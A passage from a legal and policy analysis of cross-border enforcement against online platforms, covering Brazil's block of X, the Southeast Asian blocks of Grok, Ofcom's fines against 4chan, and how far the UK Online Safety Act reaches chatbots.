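The dispute began when Justice Alexandre de Moraes, who was leading two inquiries into online threats to Brazilian democracy, ordered X to suspend accounts. Human Rights Watch (2024) traces the shutdown to accounts used to harass a police officer who worked on his investigations and to publish photographs of the officer's family. Elon Musk, who owns X, had already announced in April that it would stop obeying such orders, and Moraes had opened an investigation into him.

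On 7 August, Moraes gave X two hours to block the accounts of nine people, including a senator, or pay R$50,000 (about $9,000) a day. According to the later order to block X, reproduced in Moraes (2024), the court emailed its demand to X on the morning of 12 August. X did nothing, although Google and Meta carried out their own account-blocking orders on time. A court officer then tried to find X's legal representative. The telephone number did not work, X's staff replied that he had left the post, and his successor did not answer an email. X still had a Brazilian subsidiary with an office in São Paulo then.

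On 16 August, Moraes ordered X's lawyers to ensure that the company complied within 24 hours, or the subsidiary's administrator would face a daily fine of R$20,000, removal from her post and arrest. The next day, X announced that it was closing its Brazilian operations to protect its staff, but that Brazilians could still use the service. A Gazeta do Acre's *Moraes autoriza X a voltar a operar no Brasil* (2024) reports that X dismissed its employees and withdrew its representative. X had tried to put itself in the same position as the chatbot company in country A, with millions of users in the country but no staff there for the police to arrest.

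X had left some money in Brazil, where its subsidiary had a registered capital of R$509 million, but the court could not find enough in X's accounts to cover the fines. On 24 August, Moraes therefore made two Brazilian Starlink companies jointly liable for them. Starlink is a satellite internet provider owned by SpaceX, which Musk also controls. The court froze Starlink's Brazilian accounts before it blocked X.

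On 28 August, the court gave Musk and X's companies 24 hours to name a new representative. They let the deadline pass, and X announced that it would not comply. On 30 August, Moraes ordered Anatel, the telecommunications regulator, to have X blocked throughout Brazil until the company suspended the accounts, paid its fines and named a representative. He also set a fine of R$50,000 a day for anyone who reached X through a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a user appear to be abroad by routing their traffic through a server elsewhere.

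Brazilians lost access to X on 31 August, and on 2 September a panel of the court unanimously upheld the block. Starlink argued that it had nothing to do with the case and asked the court to release its money. According to Fortune (2024), Justice Cristiano Zanin refused.

On 11 September, Moraes ordered the banks to transfer R$18.35 million to the treasury. JURIST's *Brazil justice unblocks X and Starlink bank accounts* (2024) reports that Citibank and Itaú confirmed the transfers the next day and that Moraes then released the companies' accounts and other property. About R$7.3 million came from X and R$11.1 million, roughly 60% of the total, came from its affiliate Starlink.

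The block was still in force on 18 September when X became reachable again for many users after changing how it routed its traffic. Moraes threatened a new fine of R$5 million a day, which applied to both X and Starlink, according to Congresso em Foco's *Alexandre de Moraes multa X e Starlink em R$ 5 milhões*. The block resumed the following day. X said its return was inadvertent, but Anatel considered it a deliberate attempt to disobey the court.

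By 26 September, X had blocked the nine accounts and appointed a representative, and it asked the court to reopen the service. Moraes refused because X had not paid all its fines. According to the text printed by Correio Braziliense (2024), he told X to state, with Starlink's express agreement, whether the frozen money would be used to pay them. He also demanded R$10 million for the two days in September when X had been back online, and R$300,000 in the name of the administrator he had earlier threatened with arrest.

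On 1 October, X agreed to pay the fines (Richter, *X informs Supreme Court of commitment to pay BRL 28.6M in fines*, 2024). Three days later it sent the money to the wrong account (JURIST, *Brazil supreme court rules fine must reach correct account*, 2024) and had to wait for the transfer to be corrected. Moraes lifted the block on 8 October, about 40 days after ordering it.

It is unclear whether any of Starlink's money went towards the fines. X told the court that it would use only its own funds, but A Gazeta do Acre counts the R$11 million taken from Starlink towards the total. Either way, Brazil collected its fines within two months, which no European authority has managed with Clearview.

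### The legal basis for the block

Few people would dispute that Brazilian law applied to X, because the company sold advertising in Brazil through a local subsidiary and the accounts at issue belonged to people under investigation there. The legal basis for a judge to block the whole platform was less clear.

Moraes relied mainly on the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 internet law. Article 19 makes a platform liable for users' posts if it ignores a specific court order to remove them. Article 12 includes suspension of activities among its penalties, and Moraes cited it when he threatened to close X. But those penalties are for breaching the law's rules on handling personal data and communications, so Article 12 is an awkward basis for a dispute over blocked accounts and a missing representative. The dispute is connected to those rules through Article 11, which requires internet companies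 to respect Brazilian law when they collect or store data in Brazil. If that requirement covers every Brazilian law, a judge could suspend almost any online service for almost any breach.

Zanin (2024) relied on a more general power, Article 139 of Brazil's Code of Civil Procedure, which lets judges take the coercive measures needed to make someone obey an order. This seems a better fit, because the court was trying to make X comply and lifted the block once it did. The weakness of such a broad power is that it sets no limit of its own, so the judge has to explain why a measure is proportionate. In another vote to uphold the block, a panel member reasoned that X had repeatedly defied the court and that the other legal measures had been exhausted (Supremo Tribunal Federal, 2024).

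The duty to name a representative came from the Civil Code, which requires a foreign company authorised to operate in Brazil to keep a permanent representative there with the power to settle any question and receive court papers. This role is much stronger than a representative's under the AI Act. A commentary that Moraes quotes describes the representative as a real administrator of the company's Brazilian business. X had told the court in an earlier case that its subsidiary had no such control and could not run the platform or decide whether to obey a judge.

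Moraes concluded from these rules that companies running internet services in Brazil must have a seat in the country. Taken literally, this would apply to any foreign chatbot with Brazilian users, including thousands whose providers have never registered a company there. It is safer to read the conclusion in context, because X had closed its Brazilian company with the declared aim of avoiding the court's orders. A provider that never had an office in Brazil could at least argue that it had not evaded anything.

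### Collecting one company's fines from another

Starlink's lawyers had a strong argument. The company had not ignored an order to block anyone's account, and the law normally treats companies as separate even if the same person controls them. SpaceX shareholders other than Musk also indirectly bore part of the cost of X's behaviour.

Moraes answered that X and Starlink formed a "de facto economic group". They had no formal agreement to act together, but Musk directed both and had decided to defy the court. Moraes noted that Brazilian law makes companies in one group jointly liable for debts to employees, and that the courts have extended this to some civil and tax cases. He also cited Article 50 of the Civil Code, which lets a judge disregard the separation between companies when someone abuses it.

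The evidence that Musk controlled Starlink was good. An American filing showed that he held 50.5% of SpaceX's shares and 78.7% of its votes, and Starlink's licence application named SpaceX as the operator of the satellites. But the order gave an outdated figure for X, putting Musk's stake in its parent company at 9.2%, which is what he held before he bought Twitter in 2022.

However, control alone is not enough under Article 50, which since 2019 has stated that the existence of an economic group does not by itself justify ignoring the separation between its members. The judge also needs evidence of abuse, such as mixing the companies' assets or using a company to harm creditors. X's closure of its subsidiary may well count as abuse of X's corporate structure, but it is hard to see how Starlink took part. Fortune also reports that the panel did not discuss the freeze when it upheld the block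 on 2 September, so the five judges' agreement on the block is weak support for the freeze.

Starlink weakened its position a little by informally refusing to block X for its almost 150,000 Brazilian subscribers. Anatel confirmed the refusal on 2 September, and Starlink reversed it the next day. The refusal would have justified penalties against Starlink for breaking its duties as an internet provider, but it could not have been the reason for the freeze, which came more than a week earlier.

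The method would rarely help against an AI provider because it requires an affiliate with money in the country, which a company like DeepSeek does not seem to have. It also leaves foreign investors unsure whose debts they may have to pay.

### Millions of users who had done nothing wrong

Brazil blocked X for everyone in the country because the company would not suspend nine people. JURIST's *X must pay fines to resume activities in Brazil* (2024) reports more than 21.5 million Brazilian users, while DW's *Brazil* (2024) reports that roughly 40 million people there used X at least once a month. Users lost access during the campaign for the 6 October municipal elections.

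In a joint declaration that the Inter-American Law Review cites, the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights called blocking an entire platform an extreme measure that must meet strict legal requirements. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Statement on Brazil’s Recent Decisions on X and VPN use* asked the full Supreme Court to review whether the orders were lawful, necessary and proportionate. Access Now, a digital rights group, opposed the suspension and noted that the proceedings were still sealed.

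Moraes discussed freedom of expression at length. He accused Musk of confusing it with a "freedom of aggression" and cited John Stuart Mill, who accepted that society may restrain people to prevent harm to others. He also argued that X would spread disinformation before the elections if no court could control it. These points support acting against people who post threats, and arguably against a company that protects them, but they do not justify cutting off other users from posts that nobody considers illegal. Human Rights Watch found that the decisions it had seen did not discuss users' rights, so it was unclear whether Moraes had considered the shutdown's proportionality.

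The best defence of the block is that the court had tried milder measures first. It had emailed X, fined it, looked for its representative, threatened its administrator and frozen its accounts. X could also have ended the block at any time by obeying. The court could have raised the fines further before blocking X, but X had little money left in Brazil to seize.

The fine for using a VPN is much harder to defend. It applied to people who were not part of the case and had no chance to object. Human Rights Watch gave the example of someone who spent years building an audience on X and wanted only to save their old posts. Luiz Fux, one of the five judges, shared part of this concern. Brasil de Fato quotes his reservation that the decision should not apply indiscriminately to people and companies that had no part in the proceedings.

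### How a block works, and where it leaks

A government that blocks a website normally orders internet providers to do it. They can interfere at several points.

When someone enters a website's name, their device looks up the matching internet address, a number that identifies the server to contact, on a domain name server. An internet provider can set its own name server to return a "does not exist" response for a blocked site. This method is cheap and precise, but users can get around it by switching to a name server run by another company.

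An internet provider can also discard all traffic to the site's IP address, so the connection times out. Users cannot get around this by changing their name server. But many websites share addresses, so blocking one address can cut off access to hundreds of unrelated sites.

Some internet providers inspect the start of each connection instead. Even on an encrypted site, the browser usually sends the site's name in readable form before the encryption begins. The project OONI measures internet censorship with tests on volunteers' devices. Its *Tanzania blocked Twitter/X* describes how connections from Tanzania reached X's address in August 2024 but failed as soon as the browser sent the name. This filtering needs special equipment, and newer browsers and websites can encrypt the name too.

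Finally, Apple and Google can remove an app from their stores. That stops new downloads but leaves existing copies working, as happened with DeepSeek in Italy. Moraes ordered both companies to remove X and several VPN apps, but suspended that part of the order the same day to spare the companies possibly unnecessary disruption.

The Brazilian block worked well at first. In *Brazil blocked Twitter/X*, Yachmeneva reports OONI's measurements from more than 25 networks, including those of large providers such as Vivo and TIM. X was mostly accessible before 31 August and showed persistent signs of blocking afterwards. Some networks interfered with domain names and others blocked IP addresses. Yachmeneva dates the end of the block to 11 October, three days after Moraes ordered it lifted. However, Global Voices' *Brazil's Supreme Court lifts suspension of X after Musk backs down* (2024) found that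 the last providers had restored access by the day after his order.

#### The Cloudflare episode

The difference between the two methods became important on 18 September, after X moved its service behind Cloudflare, an American company that carries traffic for many websites. According to Brasil de Fato, X now shared internet addresses with banks and official government portals. An internet provider that blocked those addresses would have cut its customers off from their banks, which made this method impractical. Providers that had blocked the name x.com were less affected, and their customers still could not open the site.

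La Página's *La agencia de telecomunicaciones de Brasil dijo que X incumplió la orden* reports that X remained blocked on large networks such as Vivo and Claro but was accessible on small regional ones. Small providers carried 53% of Brazil's fibre service, and their association advised them not to act until the authorities gave clear instructions. That figure is a market share, not the proportion of users who could reach X, but it shows how much a national block can depend on little-known firms.

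X, rather than the providers, ended the problem. It stopped using Cloudflare shortly before 16:00 the following day, a representative of the providers' association told AFP, according to Primicias' *Sigue la guerra entre Brasil y X*. By then X faced the fine of R$5 million a day. If a company had no assets in Brazil and didn't care about fines, Anatel would have needed Cloudflare's help or a different method of blocking. An AI provider could start out in that position, since small chatbot companies commonly use services like Cloudflare.

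#### How many people get round a block?

There is better evidence from Italy, where ChatGPT was unavailable for about a month in 2023 after the Garante's order. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) compared Italy with an estimate of what would have happened there without the ban. Google searches about VPNs rose. The use of Tor bridges, which are unlisted entry points to a network that hides users' locations, rose by an average of about 9.4 percentage points over the first working week. Productivity fell but recovered fairly quickly, which suggests that many people regained access to ChatGPT or found a replacement.

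OpenAI had closed ChatGPT to Italian visitors itself, so the study does not measure how well internet providers block a site. But a VPN can get around both kinds of restriction, and the result should apply to other chatbots that people use for work. The study may understate how many people would give up on a blocked service in Brazil, where a user risked a fine of $9,000 a day.

Some Brazilians moved to other services when Brazil banned X. *A Blue Start* (2025), a study of the social network Bluesky, found a spike in new accounts at that time. A company can therefore lose users to a block, and some may not return, even if determined people can still reach the service. That matters to an owner deciding whether to comply.

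### Three governments block Grok

On 10 January 2026, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok over its sexualised images of real people, according to *Indonesia becomes first country to block xAI tool Grok* (Nangoy, 2026). Malaysia followed a day later, and the Philippines on 16 January.

#### Indonesia

The communications ministry blocked Grok because of the risk of AI-generated pornography, and it did not need a court's approval to do so. Its power to block seems to come from a 2020 ministerial regulation on private online services, which requires foreign services to register, forbids them to carry prohibited content and lets the ministry cut off access.

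Indonesia restored access to Grok on 1 February after X Corp wrote to the minister. ANTARA News' *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* quotes Alexander Sabar, the official in charge, who called the company's commitments "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision". In VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law*, the ministry says the letter lists concrete steps to improve the service and prevent abuse, some of which X said it had already taken. The ministry does not seem to have published any test of these steps.

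#### Malaysia

The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC) restricted Grok on 11 January because, according to Newswav's *MCMC lifts Grok access restrictions on X platform*, the platform's operators had not taken effective preventive action after users reported harmful content. The commission described the images as obscene, indecent and grossly offensive, terms from section 233 of the country's Communications and Multimedia Act. The same act requires licensed network companies to help prevent such offences, which is probably what allowed the commission to order a block.

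The commission also hired lawyers to start legal proceedings against X and xAI but did not specify what these would involve, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *Malaysia lifts suspension on Musk's Grok chatbot*. The Star's *MCMC restores Grok access to users in Malaysia effective today (Jan 23)* (2026) reports that the commission met X on 21 January and restored access two days later. The national news agency Bernama quotes the commission as acting on X's explanations and "initial confirmation" that the safeguards were in place. The commission thus relied on the company's word and promised to keep monitoring.

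#### The Philippines

The Philippine authorities moved fastest. The telecommunications regulator blocked Grok within 24 hours of the government's request, according to Manila Bulletin's *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI* (2026). GizGuide's *DICT lifts ban* (2026) cites the Cybercrime Prevention Act as the legal basis. That is a little surprising, because in 2014 the country's Supreme Court struck down the act's express power to block online content without a court order. The act still criminalizes child sexual abuse material, and the government may have relied on that together with the regulator's control over telecoms companies.

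xAI pledged to disable the features for manipulating images and to keep pornography off the service. NTD's *Philippines to End Ban on X’s AI Chatbot Grok* (2026) reports that it would modify the tool specifically for the Philippines. This partly answers the objection that a single country cannot demand changes without imposing them on everyone, since a company can turn off an image feature for visitors from one country without retraining the model.

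Reports differ on whether anyone tested Grok after it was fixed. Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* says several agencies carried out a technical assessment before the block ended on 21 January. Daily Tribune's *Grok AI back online in PHL after safety fixes* (2026) says the assessment took place before the block began and that the government confirmed the fixes on 23 January. If the second account is right, the agencies may have examined only the faulty version.

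Officials could easily have checked by uploading a photograph of a consenting colleague and trying the prompts that had worked before. A few such tests would not have proved that nobody could bypass the safeguards, but they would have revealed a feature that X had failed to switch off.

#### What the blocks could not reach

The three governments ordered their own internet providers to block the service and then negotiated with its owner by letter or in meetings. None of them appears to have acted through a local subsidiary of X or xAI. A regulator could take the same steps with the company in country A.

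The Grok chatbot is available inside X as well as in its own app and on its own website, which complicated the blocks. Internet providers can block Grok's website by name, but they cannot distinguish requests to Grok inside X from other X traffic. To stop those requests, they would need X's cooperation or have to block the whole platform, as Brazil had done.

### What made the owners comply

| | X in Brazil | Grok in Indonesia | Grok in Malaysia | Grok in the Philippines |
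|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of block | About 40 days | 22 days | 12 days | 5 to 7 days |
| Main demand | Suspend nine people's accounts, name a representative, pay fines | Prevent sexualised images and follow local law | Prevent sexualised images and follow local law | Remove image manipulation and pornography |
| What the owner gave | Everything demanded, including R$28.6 million | Written commitments | Confirmation that safeguards were in place | A pledge to change Grok for the country |
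| How the authorities could verify it | Accounts, documents and payment all open to checking | No published test | X's own confirmation | Unclear whether anyone tested the fix |

Brazil's block lasted longest, partly because the court demanded more and partly because it insisted on proof of compliance. It kept X blocked for almost two weeks after the company had suspended the accounts and named a representative. The Southeast Asian governments wanted a safer product, which is harder to verify than a payment, and they unblocked Grok on less evidence.

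It is hard to tell how much the Brazilian block achieved by itself. Human Rights Watch cites Brazilian media reports that Musk gave in because of the effect on Starlink. An analyst quoted by Michigan Public (2024) thought X more likely complied because it was losing millions of users, and the advertising revenue they brought, in its third-largest market. X complied about two weeks after the court had released Starlink's accounts, which supports the analyst's explanation, but the new daily fine of 18 September also applied to Starlink. Before complying, X had also tried and failed to get back online without the court's permission.

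Musk's principles were probably not much of an obstacle to X's compliance. Brazil's prosecutor general cited a news report that X had obeyed hundreds of removal orders from India and Turkey without complaint. The Indian government had threatened to arrest Twitter's employees in 2021, so in India, as in Brazil, the company stood to lose more than its users.

The Grok blocks coincided with even more pressure from elsewhere. Regulators in several countries were investigating, and the European Commission opened its own proceedings in January. X limited Grok's image editing in the middle of that month, after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok but at about the same time as the Philippines did. The Philippines may therefore have obtained a promise to do what X was already doing. The Indonesian and Malaysian blocks may have hastened the change, though X would have had good reason to make it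 without them.

In all four cases the owner wanted to return. Even so, the three Southeast Asian governments restored access to Grok without publicly requiring an explanation of what had gone wrong inside the product. A company that runs a free chatbot with few users in the country might accept the block.

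## 4chan against Ofcom: when the home country resists

The owners of X and Grok gave way because they wanted their users back. 4chan, an American forum where people post images and text anonymously, has refused since the spring of 2025 to give Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, the information it demands. 4chan has also sued Ofcom in an American court, and it has allies in Washington who regard foreign rules for American websites as censorship.

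### Which foreign services the Online Safety Act covers

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 sets duties for services where users can see each other's posts, search services, and sites that publish pornography. Forums such as 4chan must assess how likely users are to come across illegal content, reduce that risk, and explain in their terms of service how they protect people. If they allow pornography, they must also use "highly effective" age checks to keep children away from it.

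A foreign service falls under the Act if it has "links with the United Kingdom". According to Ofcom's *Provisional Decision* (2025) in the 4chan case, any one of these is enough:

- It has a significant number of UK users.
- UK users are one of its target markets.
- People in the UK can use it, and there are reasonable grounds to believe that users' posts there pose a material risk of significant harm to them.

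The third test can cover a site that has few British users and never sought any, whereas the GDPR requires signs that a company targeted the market or monitored people there. The first test is also flexible because Ofcom has no standard definition of a "significant number" and decides case by case.

4chan made Ofcom's task easier by advertising its British audience. Its page for advertisers claimed more than 20 million visitors a month, 7% of them from the UK, or about 1.4 million people. Outside estimates put the British figure at only 265,000 to 360,000, but Ofcom considered even hundreds of thousands significant. It also treated the page as evidence that Britain was a target market, because 4chan was using its British visitors to sell advertising.

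The duties cover only the service's design, operation and use in the UK. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that Ofcom does not expect platforms to restrict what people in other countries see. A provider can therefore comply by treating British visitors differently, or avoid most of the duties by blocking those visitors.

### What Ofcom can do

An information notice from Ofcom obliges the recipient to supply documents or data, including documents it keeps abroad. Ignoring a notice is a breach of the Act and a criminal offence. The Act does not require foreign providers to appoint a representative to receive these notices. Instead, Ofcom may email a notice to any contact address the provider publishes, and it counts as delivered 48 hours later unless someone proves otherwise.

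The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue from the regulated service, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order other companies to disrupt the provider's business, according to its *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025). The court can order payment and advertising firms to withdraw their services. If that would not prevent significant harm, the court can order internet access providers or app stores to cut off access in the UK. It can also make interim orders in urgent cases.

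These conditions are easier to meet than the DSA's, since the breach need not involve a crime that threatens anyone's life or safety. But an order's usefulness depends on which firms the court can bind. If 4chan takes payments through a company with no British business, a British court has no more power over that company than over 4chan.

### The unanswered notices and the fines

On 27 March 2025, and again on 8 April, Ofcom offered 4chan an introductory meeting, but it received no reply. On 14 April it sent its first information notice, which required 4chan to provide a copy of its assessment of the risks from illegal content by 29 April. Ofcom opened an investigation on 10 June. Six days later it sent a second notice, the *Final legal notice requiring the provision of specified information*, to find out how much 4chan earned, because it needed the figure to calculate a fine.

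4chan answered neither. In August Ofcom announced that it intended to fine 4chan, and 4chan sued two weeks later. Ofcom imposed the fine in October and much larger ones the following March.

| Date | Breach | Fine | Further daily penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 October 2025 | Not answering the two notices | £20,000 | £100, for up to 60 days |
| 19 March 2026 | No effective age checks for pornography | £450,000 | £500, until 1 June at the latest |
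| 19 March 2026 | No adequate assessment of the risks from illegal content | £50,000 | £200, until 1 June at the latest |
| 19 March 2026 | No explanation in the terms of service of how 4chan protects users from illegal content | £20,000 | £100, until 1 June at the latest |

*4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026) reports that the first daily penalty reached its limit of £6,000. The later daily penalties started on 3 April, the day after Ofcom's deadline, and could add £48,000 over 60 days. If 4chan did nothing, it would owe £594,000 in all. As with Locatefamily.com in the Netherlands, the amount would then stop growing unless Ofcom opened another case.

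Ofcom could prove the first breach without seeing any of 4chan's records. Katten's *Lessons Learnt from Ofcom's First Enforcement of the Online Safety Act* notes that Ofcom counted 4chan's lack of cooperation against it and may treat the breach as a reason for harsher penalties later. But the fine did not get Ofcom the risk assessment, and Ofcom cannot tell from London whether 4chan ever wrote one.

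### 4chan's three objections

#### No presence in Britain

4chan Community Support LLC, a Delaware company, told the American court it had "no presence, infrastructure, or operations abroad". It argues that Britain cannot regulate a company that does nothing there. Ofcom replies that the Act expressly covers services provided from outside the UK, and that 4chan's British users and its advertising connect it to the country.

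Muffett, a blogger who opposes the Act, quotes Ofcom's explanation that it does not claim authority over every use of these services worldwide. Muffett still thinks Ofcom makes Britain look silly by claiming powers it cannot exercise over an American company.

Ofcom has the better argument about who may make the rules. 4chan promotes its British audience to advertisers, and it could block those users if it found British law unacceptable. 4chan's lack of property in Britain matters only when Ofcom tries to collect a fine.

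#### Notices sent by email

4chan also argues that Ofcom should have used the Mutual Legal Assistance Treaty between the US and the UK, under which each government passes on the other's requests for legal help. It says Ofcom's notices have no legal effect in the US because they were sent by email.

Ofcom replies that section 208 of the Act allows it to serve notices by email. It wrote to three addresses on 4chan's contact page, the only contact details the site published, and received no message that delivery had failed. In July it also wrote to Capitol Services, the agent that Delaware law requires 4chan to have for receiving legal documents. Capitol Services confirmed the same day that it had forwarded the email to its contact at 4chan.

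After that, 4chan could hardly claim not to know about the notices, but its knowledge did not make them legally valid in the United States. The treaty covers criminal matters and Ofcom was asking regulatory questions, so the treaty may have been the wrong channel. But ignoring such a notice is a crime under British law, which gives 4chan some reason to invoke the treaty.

Email is the more practical method for a regulator at home. Greece's consulate in New York waited two years for someone from Clearview to collect a decision, while Ofcom could treat its emailed notices as delivered after two days and start counting towards a penalty.

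#### The First Amendment

The third objection is based on the First Amendment to the American Constitution, which protects freedom of speech from the government. 4chan argues that Ofcom's demands are void in America because Ofcom is trying to make an American company restrict speech that is lawful there. Katten's *Dear Ofcom, your case is legally void* lists further objections based on unreasonable searches, due process and section 230, an American law that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

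Ofcom answers that the First Amendment binds the American government and not foreign regulators. That holds in a British court, but it would not settle the matter if Ofcom asked an American court for help. In 1995 a federal court in Washington refused to enforce a British libel judgment because it conflicted with American protections for speech.

The objection would probably work better against some duties than others. Britain criminalises some speech that the First Amendment protects, such as certain ways of stirring up hatred, so an American judge might well refuse to help enforce duties about illegal content. Age checks are different because the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law in June 2025 that requires them on websites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. 4chan might fall below that proportion, but £450,000 of its fines were for breaching the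 age-check duty, which American states also impose on some websites.

### The lawsuit in Washington

On 27 August 2025, 4chan and Kiwi Farms, a discussion forum run by a West Virginia company called Lolcow, sued Ofcom in the federal district court in Washington. They asked the court to declare the Act unenforceable against them and to issue two permanent injunctions, according to Inside Global Tech's *4chan and Kiwi Farms ask federal US court to declare unenforceability* (2025).

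Kiwi Farms was in a weaker position because it had blocked British users. Ofcom then suspended its inquiry, took no formal action, and argued that the forum had no dispute left for a court to decide.

Ofcom's main defence was immunity. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act bars lawsuits in the United States against foreign governments and their agencies unless an exception applies. MLex's *4chan lacks jurisdiction to sue foreign regulator in US, UK's Ofcom says* (2025) reports that Ofcom asked for dismissal on this ground in December. Three days after filing the motion, Ofcom told 4chan that it was extending its investigation to age checks.

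The forums relied on the exception for commercial activity. They pointed out that Ofcom charges platforms fees, and argued that only private parties may lawfully moderate online content in America. Ofcom answered that investigating companies and punishing breaches are government functions, regardless of what the American Constitution allows the American government to do. It compared itself to its American counterpart, the Federal Communications Commission, which nobody could sue in London over its rules.

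Judge Rudolph Contreras agreed with Ofcom on 15 September 2026 and dismissed the case. He wrote that the forums wanted to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield". They could challenge Ofcom's decisions in Britain, or defend themselves in America if Ofcom ever tried to collect there.

Muffett finds it absurd that Ofcom ignores American law when it fines 4chan but relies on it to avoid being sued. These positions are less contradictory than they seem, because immunity prevents one country's courts from judging another country's official acts but does not oblige them to enforce those acts.

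The judge did not decide whether Ofcom's demands violate the First Amendment, but he offered 4chan some encouragement. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026), written by 4chan's lawyer, quotes him at length, including passages noting that American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution and need not enforce foreign penalties at all. The rule on penalties also protects Clearview. The judge's remarks do not bind a later court, but Ofcom can expect 4chan to cite them.

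### Eleven fines, two payments

On 20 October 2026 Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, gave evidence to a House of Commons committee. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) cites a report by the political website Guido Fawkes that companies had paid only two of the eleven fines issued under the Act. Four of the sites concerned had blocked British visitors, and three were running unchanged.

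Dawes told the committee that if foreign courts got in the way, Ofcom might eventually have to accept "that we won't be able to recover that money". She was speaking about collecting fines, not about blocking, so Byrne goes too far in calling this a concession of defeat.

The figures are also better for Ofcom if its aim was to protect people in Britain, because children there cannot easily open the four sites that left. In October 2025, Engadget's *UK regulator fines 4chan for ignoring Online Safety Act demands* reported similar results from investigations into child sexual abuse material on file-sharing services. Two services installed tools that detect and remove such images, and four others blocked British visitors.

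After a site withdraws from a country, the regulator still needs to check whether people there can reach it. Katten reports that Ofcom continued investigating some sites because people in Britain could reach copies of them at other addresses. Ofcom also keeps a watchlist of sites that have restricted British access (Ofcom, 2025).

Byrne says that Ofcom has contacted about 200 American platforms and that only four, all Byrne's clients, refused. Byrne means these figures as a measure of British overreach, but they also suggest that open defiance is rare. They do not show how many platforms complied, because some of the others may have ignored Ofcom or left the British market.

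Companies with a substantial British business have fought Ofcom in British courts instead. On 30 October 2026 Meta, TikTok and X lost a High Court challenge to notices in which Ofcom asked, among other things, how many users had seen harmful content, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026). They cannot treat Ofcom's letters as 4chan does, because Ofcom could collect a fine from their British offices and revenue.

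By December 2026 Ofcom did not appear to have asked a court to block 4chan, and no appeal against the American dismissal had become public. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels* reports that Ofcom renewed its demand for the £520,000 and that Byrne replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster.

A block would be the obvious next step, and Byrne accepts that Britain has a sovereign right to impose one. Byrne adds that 4chan has already taken this into account and considers it an acceptable consequence. That makes 4chan a harder case than X in Brazil. Blocking the site would keep out many British visitors but probably would not persuade the company to hand over a risk assessment.

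### How the United States has backed its companies

A regulator that cannot reach a provider can normally hope for help from the provider's home country. American politicians have instead tried to make enforcement from abroad harder, though most of their measures remain proposals or threats.

| Measure | What it does | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SPEECH Act | Stops American courts from enforcing foreign libel judgments that fall short of American protections for speech | Law since 2010 |
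| Visa policy on foreign "censorship" | Lets the State Department refuse entry to people it holds responsible for censoring Americans | In use since 2025 |
| Tariffs over digital rules | Would punish countries for regulating or taxing American technology companies | Threatened |
| Federal GRANITE Act | Would remove foreign regulators' immunity and let Americans sue them | Before both houses of Congress |
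| HOMEFRONT Act | Would also remove immunity and allow such suits | Before the House of Representatives |
| State GRANITE bills | Would create a right to sue foreign regulators under state law | None seems to have become law |

The GRANITE Act would reverse the result of the 4chan case, because Ofcom won on immunity alone. A state such as Wyoming could pass its own version, but the federal immunity law also applies in state courts, so Ofcom could raise the same defence there until Congress changed that law.

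If Congress did pass the bill, 4chan would have the same problem as Ofcom: collecting money from a party in another country. It might win damages from Ofcom in Washington, but British courts would be unlikely to enforce the award, and Ofcom probably has little property in America to seize. The threat could still make smaller regulators cautious, since they would have to pay American lawyers or accept judgments against them.

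In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans under the visa policy, including Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the DSA. The other four worked for organisations that campaign against online hatred and disinformation, and two of them were British. None of the five worked for Ofcom. Like the criminal complaint against Clearview's executives, a visa ban mainly hurts people who want to travel.

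Trade retaliation could hurt a whole economy. In February 2025 President Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign taxes and rules on American technology companies, and to examine whether British and EU policies undermined free speech. That December the US trade representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named several possible targets, including the French AI developer Mistral. Neither step itself imposed a tariff, and the December threat targeted the EU rather than Britain.

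In August 2025 the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission also warned large American technology firms by letter that weakening Americans' privacy or censoring them to satisfy foreign governments could break American consumer law. He mentioned both the DSA and the Online Safety Act. A company can avoid most of that conflict by applying British rules only to British users, which is all Ofcom says it wants.

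This support has limits. The US Justice Department backed X in its case against the European Commission, but X still changed its service in Europe. Political help at home makes it easier to refuse a fine, but it does not make up for losing customers in a market the company wants to keep.

### Ofcom and AI services

The Online Safety Act covers only some chatbots. Ofcom has explained that a chatbot falls outside the Act if users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. The Act does cover sites where users share companion characters they have made, and chatbots that search the web.

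In November 2025 Ofcom fined an AI service for the first time. It fined Itai Tech, which ran a "nudify" site that used AI to undress people in photographs, £50,000 for not having proper age checks and £5,000 for not answering an information request. The site seems to have blocked British visitors after Ofcom began investigating. The larger fine concerned children's access to pornography, so the company could have avoided it by checking its customers' ages, even if it still undressed women without their consent.

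In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into Novi, which runs a companion chatbot service, also over age checks. The same month it began investigating X over sexualised images Grok had produced. Ofcom could examine how X dealt with images that spread on its platform, but said gaps in the Act's coverage of chatbots prevented it from investigating xAI over the creation of illegal images on Grok's separate service.

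Other AI services left the British market without waiting for a fine. Civitai, an American site where people share image-generating models, blocked British visitors in July 2025, citing the burden of complying with the Act. This may be the cheapest response for a small company, and Ofcom can do little to stop it. British users lose the lawful parts of the service along with the harmful ones.

The chatbot company in country A could probably keep its British users without being regulated by Ofcom. If its chatbot gave medical advice only from what the model had learned in training, it would fall outside the Act. In February 2026 the British government announced plans to extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots, but even dangerous advice about doses is not usually illegal content.

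## Open-weight models with no provider to address

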